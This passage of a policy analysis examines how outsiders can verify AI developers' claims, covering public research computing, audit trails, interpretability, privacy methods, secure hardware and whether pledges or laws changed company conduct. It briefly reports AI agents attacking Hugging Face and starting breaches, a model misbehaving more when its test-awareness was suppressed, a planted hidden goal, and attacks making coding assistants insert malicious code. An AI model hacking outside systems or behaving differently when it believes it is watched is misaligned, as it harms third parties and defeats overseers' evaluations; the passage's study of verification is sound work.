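Testing a model requires far less computing power than training one. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. The original allocation would have been enough for nearly 4,000 tests of that size, or about 400 if the chips ran at a tenth of their full speed. A shared facility can also provide enough memory to load the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 chip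 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory with four H100s could not load it without compressing it.

American academics have far too little public computing power to repeat a frontier training run, but enough for many serious tests of models whose weights are public.

### How many projects check companies' claims

By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. There seems to be no public count of how many tested a developer's claims.

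NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects. Two apply AI, one to identify farm pests and the other to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. The other three study AI itself. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. A Cornell team found that AI systems got worse at manipulating knots as the knots became more complex. A Northeastern University project gives researchers a way to examine the internal computations of large language models. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* also describes a group of doctoral students at the University of Utah who are testing the reliability of compressed language models.

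Work like this could expose a false claim, but none of the descriptions mentions a specific company claim that the researchers set out to check. Agencies also pick such examples for publicity, so they are poor evidence about the other projects. To find out, NSF could ask each applicant whether the project tests a developer's public statement and, if so, which one.

NSF also committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to fully open models that the Allen Institute for AI is developing for scientific research. NSF's share is more than twice its award for running NAIRR. Academics can study such models in far more detail than commercial ones, although a fault found in an open model may not exist in a closed one.

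Private donors provide much of the variety in NAIRR's resources, and NSF counted 28 private contributors by the pilot's second anniversary. When the pilot began, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the social effects of AI. Public funding was supposed to keep researchers from depending on the companies they study, but a researcher who used those credits to test OpenAI's claims would depend on OpenAI.

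### Britain, New York, California and the companies

Britain's AI Research Resource is more clearly connected to outside testing. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. That makes it about as powerful as the whole American pilot was at first, though Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's. The government promised the body that became the AI Security Institute priority access. However, the institute's testers are civil servants, not the academics the 2020 request was about.

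Several American states have their own plans. New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities that started in 2024 with over $400 million in public and private money, already runs computers for its members. California's CalCompute is mostly a plan. A state law, SB 53, created a group to design a public computing cluster and report by January 2027, but did not fund the cluster.

Companies mainly offer access to their own products. Google lends academics its AI chips, and OpenAI gives approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025, so $1,000 would buy 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. It would buy fewer if the model reasoned at length before answering, but still enough for a graduate student to run a respectable test.

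### Whether access matters more than computing power

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues could assume that AI developers mostly published their research, and that a lack of computing power often stopped others from reproducing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep the weights of their best models secret, so academics can't run those models themselves, however much computing power they have.

| Claim | What an academic needs to check it |
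| --- | --- |
| A model with public weights refuses dangerous requests | Enough chips to run it |
| A closed model gets a certain score on a public test | Paid access to the same version |
| A closed model has no hidden goals | Its weights, or experiments that the developer runs on request |
| A company monitors its AI agents | Internal records and interviews |
| A training run used a certain amount of computing power | The training logs, or enough chips to repeat the run |

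Lack of computing power is the main obstacle only to checking the first claim and, if the company won't share its logs, the last. For the leading American models, lack of access now limits scrutiny more than lack of computing power does. Anthropic's experiment with a planted goal supports this, since the only team that failed to find the goal was the one without access to the model's weights. Computing power is still the main constraint for DeepSeek's models and others with public weights.

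The CREATE AI Act includes "structured access to AI models" among the resources NAIRR would offer. If researchers got enough access, it could help outside scrutiny more than another supercomputer would. Legal protection for researchers would matter too.

### Audit trails

An audit trail is a log of how people designed and built a system and what the system then did. Brundage and colleagues wanted standards bodies to publish their requirements for such logs free of charge. The international bodies ISO and IEC have since worked on a standard for AI logging, though they normally charge for their standards. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU has postponed that requirement along with others.

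AI developers keep detailed records. METR used OpenAI's to work out how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so an audit trail can convince outsiders when a company agrees to share it. But OpenAI shared its records after a serious accident, and developers do not routinely share theirs.

An outsider also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. A company can give each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company gives an auditor the last fingerprint of each day, it can't later rewrite the log unnoticed, though it could still have left things out when it first wrote the log.

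### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity in a neural network that correspond to concepts. They can strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they expected. Brundage and colleagues wanted this research to support audits, but warned that a clear explanation can be wrong about what a model is doing and so create unwarranted trust.

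Anthropic used the method in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Its staff found internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often, which casts some doubt on its good conduct in ordinary tests. Anthropic published this result even though it was unflattering, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the model's weights. Goodfire's work at OpenAI likewise goes mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Northeastern's NAIRR project lets academics run similar experiments, but only on models that are open to them.

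### Privacy-preserving machine learning

Developers can protect personal data with federated learning, in which each phone trains a model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model. The model may still memorise some of the data, so developers can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise. Encrypted computation lets a model work on data that its operator cannot read, but is slow.

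Google combines federated learning and differential privacy in its phone keyboard. In 2025 it also published VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and a privacy budget of 2. That budget allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 7.4, compared with three in the coin-flipping survey. The guarantee covers single passages of about 1,000 tokens, so someone whose details appear in many passages gets less protection. Privacy also reduced the model's performance, which Google said was about the same as that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

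Anyone can try to extract VaultGemma's training data because its weights are public, but whether Google's claim about the privacy budget is true depends on how Google ran the training. The leading developers make no such claim for their most capable models. Governments have done part of the work on the common standards that Brundage and colleagues wanted. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy.

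### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data even from the machine's operator. The computer's chip can also produce an "attestation", a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending any data, a user's device can check that the fingerprint matches software that outside experts have inspected.

Brundage and colleagues wanted similar protection on specialised AI chips, but adding it to each new design was expensive. Nvidia built it into the H100, announced in 2022. In 2025 Meta introduced a system of this kind for WhatsApp's AI features, and Google introduced one for AI features that process personal data in the cloud. Of the five tools, secure hardware comes closest to proving a claim to ordinary users.

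Attestation has a serious weakness, though. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone who attaches a device to a server's memory can steal its keys and forge attestations. The company that owns the server is best placed to do this, and users want an enclave partly so they don't have to trust that company. Attestation also proves only which software is running, so a chatbot in a perfectly secure enclave can still give dangerous advice.

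### Precise accounts of computing power

Outsiders can check Meta's reported figures for training its largest Llama 3.1 model against each other. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times its parameters times the tokens it learns from. For this model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that also gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. At full speed, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in those hours, so they ran at about 35% of full speed, which is plausible.

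Published totals for the computing power used to train a model leave a lot out. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip hours for its V3 model but said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. No leading developer seems to have published the detailed account of a whole project that Brundage and colleagues requested. Developers customarily shared rough totals in 2020, but the custom has weakened, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish them for their best models. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training, but the public has no right to see the figure. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR confidential data on its computing power.

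### Grades

The scale was designed for developers, but for academic computing the table applies it to governments. For the technical tools, the table grades their use in proving claims to outsiders.

| Practice | Grade | Required by law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public computing power for academics | Common | No |
| Use of that computing power to check developers' claims | Piloted | No |
| Audit trails | Piloted | In the EU for high-risk systems, but postponed |
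| Interpretability | Piloted | No |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Piloted | No |
| Secure hardware | Piloted | No |
| Precise accounts of computing power | Not taken up | Only a figure for training, in the EU |

Audit trails and interpretability would rate higher if use inside companies were enough. Most of the proof that has reached outsiders concerns privacy, probably because people can withhold their messages until a company reassures them. Someone whom a hijacked AI agent might harm can't apply that pressure, and may not be a customer.

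## Whether promises or laws changed conduct

The proposals of 2018 to 2020 were mostly requests from researchers to companies. From 2023, governments got groups of companies to publicly promise many of the same things, including red teaming, bounties and sharing information about risks. Researchers have since compared these pledges with what the companies disclosed, but it is harder to tell whether a pledge, a law or something else made the companies act.

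### Three collective pledges

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not xAI | 16 companies at first, including all five leading developers and Mistral | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
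| Main promises | Eight, from red teaming to research on risks to society | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks stay too high | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| Legal penalty for breaking them | None | None | None |

The 2023 White House commitments covered internal and external red teaming, information sharing, protection of unreleased model weights, bounties for finding vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first seven companies limited these promises to models more powerful than any already released, so the promises would never have applied to a company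 that stayed behind the leader. For the eight companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). His successor revoked the order, but the commitments stayed in place.

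At Seoul the companies promised something easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in early 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. According to a UK government press release, a company that couldn't stay below it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The 2026 accord is less detailed. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying that it may make sense to make the steps law over time. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee could oversee the industry, but Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* said it was unclear whether the committee's decisions would have any force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’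 accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the two earlier pledges.

Companies have been slow to keep some of these promises. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government's new institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute early access later that year.

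### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, got 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only eight showed that outsiders had red teamed them.

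The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they counted Palantir as meeting none of the requirements for the first figure and all of them for the second.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Some high scores are also misleading, because companies whose models didn't generate audio or images received full marks for labelling such content. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so their agreement was roughly 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which came from the vague wording of the commitments.

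The bigger problem is that the study has no baseline for what companies did before signing, so a company that changed nothing afterward could score as well as one that changed a great deal. OpenAI, for example, had already had outsiders test GPT-4 before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index does measure, at several points in time, how much companies disclose about the data, computing power, testing and use of their main models. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

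| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what they had already published. The companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The paper partly credits the index for the improvement. This is plausible, and it suggests that a public ranking can get companies to disclose more. But companies can disclose more without changing how they build or test their models.

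The scores behind the 2025 fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers demanded more for several indicators that year and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The new companies don't explain the whole fall, though. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that also took part in 2024 and whose scores fell, by 15.5 points on average. The stricter requirements probably explain some of this, but they alone are unlikely to explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2. At least one company clearly disclosed less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, and in 2025 it did not.

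The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to cover more of what companies do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence that included public documents, test results, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator was whether the company had endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than safe conduct.

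The Institute acknowledged that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Its evidence ended on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the breaches that its models had begun in April, and five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts, who ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, could not take either into account.

All three scorecards therefore mostly grade published documents, and a company can improve its grade by publishing more. They are better at identifying companies that don't even claim to follow a practice, such as those with no safety framework.

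Expert support for a practice is an even weaker guide to what companies do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading laboratories should do, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should red team their models, and 98% that third parties should audit the models. Both practices would have had majority support even if everyone who did not reply had disagreed.

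Yet by 2026 most leading developers ran red teams routinely, while full audits had been tried only a few times. The survey asked about audits of models, which are narrower than full audits, but developers also use outside testing less regularly than their own red teams. An expert can sincerely favour audits without having to pay for one or show an auditor trade secrets, and an employee who answers a survey cannot commit the company to anything.

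### Red teaming and system cards

The dates and citations are clear enough for two practices to test what started them.

| | Red teaming | System cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | The Malicious Use report of 2018 and the report on verifiable claims of 2020 | The model cards paper of 2019 |
| Use by OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | A model card for GPT-2 in 2019, then a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 |
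| Acknowledged source | GPT-4's system card took its definition of red teaming from the 2020 report | GPT-4's system card credited model cards |
| Collective pledge | July 2023 | July 2023, as public reporting |
| Legal duty | EU, August 2025 | EU, August 2025, mostly to regulators and business customers; California, January 2026 |

OpenAI adopted both practices before it made any collective pledge and more than two years before any of these legal duties applied. It may have expected a law, since the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021.

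The citations are good evidence that the proposals influenced OpenAI. But Miles Brundage, who was first author of both reports on red teaming, worked at OpenAI when it published the GPT-4 card, so the company was partly citing its own employee. The idea may have spread within OpenAI more through him and his colleagues than through the reports. Other developers could have copied OpenAI without reading either report.

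Outside pressure seems to have mattered more for developers that were slow to adopt system cards. xAI published its late card for Grok 4 in August 2025, the month the EU's rules took effect. The timing suggests that the law influenced xAI, but xAI did not yet have to document Grok 4, because the EU gave models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. People had also publicly criticised xAI for the missing card.

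There is a stronger case that the Seoul commitments themselves changed conduct, because they set a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta and xAI published their first safety frameworks just as the summit took place, though xAI's was only a draft. No law then required either company to have a framework.

Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, seven had signed the pledge at Seoul. By mid-2026, all five American signatories had published full frameworks. Z.ai, which signed under its older name, Zhipu, had not published one, and the Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were not among the original signatories, had not published frameworks either. Companies that signed were more likely to publish, but a company's country predicts the result better, since all five American companies published a full framework and none of the other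 four did. The pledge may have worked only where customers, journalists and employees were already watching for a framework.

### What else could explain the changes

The people who wrote the proposals are part of the explanation. Two people who worked on the Malicious Use report helped found Anthropic, and Brundage and other authors worked at OpenAI. These two companies got the highest grades in the AI Safety Index and the highest scores for the White House commitments. But people worried about safety may have chosen companies that already shared their concerns. The scorecards are also connected to the proposals and the people who wrote them. Wan and colleagues cite the 2020 report among the literature behind their original indicators, and Wang and colleagues thank Brundage for discussions. A company where these ideas are popular will tend to do well on tests that draw on them.

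Departures are a rough test of how much a practice depends on individuals. Twitter did not continue its bias bounty after dismissing the team that ran it. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, and the company has since admitted more outside evaluators than before. Outside testing at OpenAI evidently no longer depended on him by then, though other supporters may have stayed.

Red teaming and bounties might have spread without any proposal, because software companies already used both. If this were the main reason, practices with a precedent in computer security should have spread further than others, but the record is mixed. Red teaming has spread widely, but so have system cards, which did not come from security. Companies have not adopted bounties for bias, despite the long history of bounties in security. Wang and colleagues noticed that Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty without stating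 that it covered the company's AI systems. A company can have the staff, budget and procedures for a practice and still not clearly apply it to AI. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, which may be enough to raise the grade for safety bounties from "piloted" to "common".

Differences in customers may explain some of the differences in transparency. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78. A bank that buys a model can send the developer a list of questions, which an ordinary user can't. However, Amazon also focuses on businesses and was in the middle group, which averaged 36. That group included all five Frontier Model Forum members in the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from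 a very high one.

Public incidents affect what companies promise. The White House commitments of 2023 treated hacking mainly as something a person might do with a model's help. Under the accord of September 2026, companies also promise controls to stop their own models from hacking other systems. The obvious reason is the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. Incidents are less useful for explaining practices that began before them. Companies may also lose interest once the news coverage ends.

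So far, laws have influenced companies mostly before taking effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the first four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

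California's SB 53 could explain both changes. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as companies had promised at Seoul, and lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This gives companies a reason to write down more of their procedures, but also a reason to avoid promises they might later regret. Some of the companies cited competition instead, and nobody has shown that legal advice led to the weaker pledges. Still, enforcing whatever companies choose to promise may lead them to promise less. Legislators could avoid this problem by setting the minimum in the law itself.

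### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Those who believe developers can cooperate can point out that red teaming and system cards spread before any law required them, and that even xAI published something when the Seoul deadline arrived. Comparing companies that signed a pledge with similar ones that didn't, before and after the signing, would show how much of this was due to the pledge. Using only documents from before July 2023, researchers could apply Wang's 30 indicators to companies that signed the White House commitments and to companies that never did, such as Mistral and Midjourney. If the signatories' scores then rose from 35% to 53% and the others' from 15% to 33%, both groups would have gained 18 points, and the pledge would seem to have added nothing. If the others had reached only 20%, the pledge's estimated effect would be 13 points.

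Supporters of verification can argue that companies mostly kept the promises that outsiders could check. Most of the Seoul signatories in the AI Safety Index had published a framework, which is easy to check, but few showed that they protected their weights, which is much harder to check. The same pattern could appear even if companies kept both promises, because a scorecard built on public documents will always find less evidence of hidden work.

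The accord offers a better test because six companies made the same promises under different degrees of scrutiny. Evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, while the other companies have published little about any such arrangement. If scrutiny makes companies keep their promises, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should break into outside systems less often per agent. Researchers would have to count only break-ins that the victims detected themselves, as Hugging Face did, because evaluators will also uncover incidents that would stay hidden at the other companies.

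Sceptics of voluntary norms can reply that companies kept the promises that took little effort and weakened those that could set them back. A few employees can produce a framework in some weeks, whereas a pause can make a company lose its lead. On this view, a law with penalties should change conduct where a pledge did not. Mistral's failing grade does not refute this, even though it is the only European company in the index and Europe has the strictest law. The EU's rules apply to any model sold there, including American ones, so comparing companies by their home country does not test the law. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was also not due to begin until August 2026, after the experts had finished grading.

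Grades from before and after that date would be more informative, especially for requirements with no counterpart in American law. Comparing the same product in different markets would be better still. If a developer gives a model stronger safeguards in Europe than in the United States, the law is the likely reason. If the safeguards are identical, the company may be following a norm, or it may find one version cheaper to maintain. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking at models that a company sells only outside Europe, where it saves nothing by following European rules.
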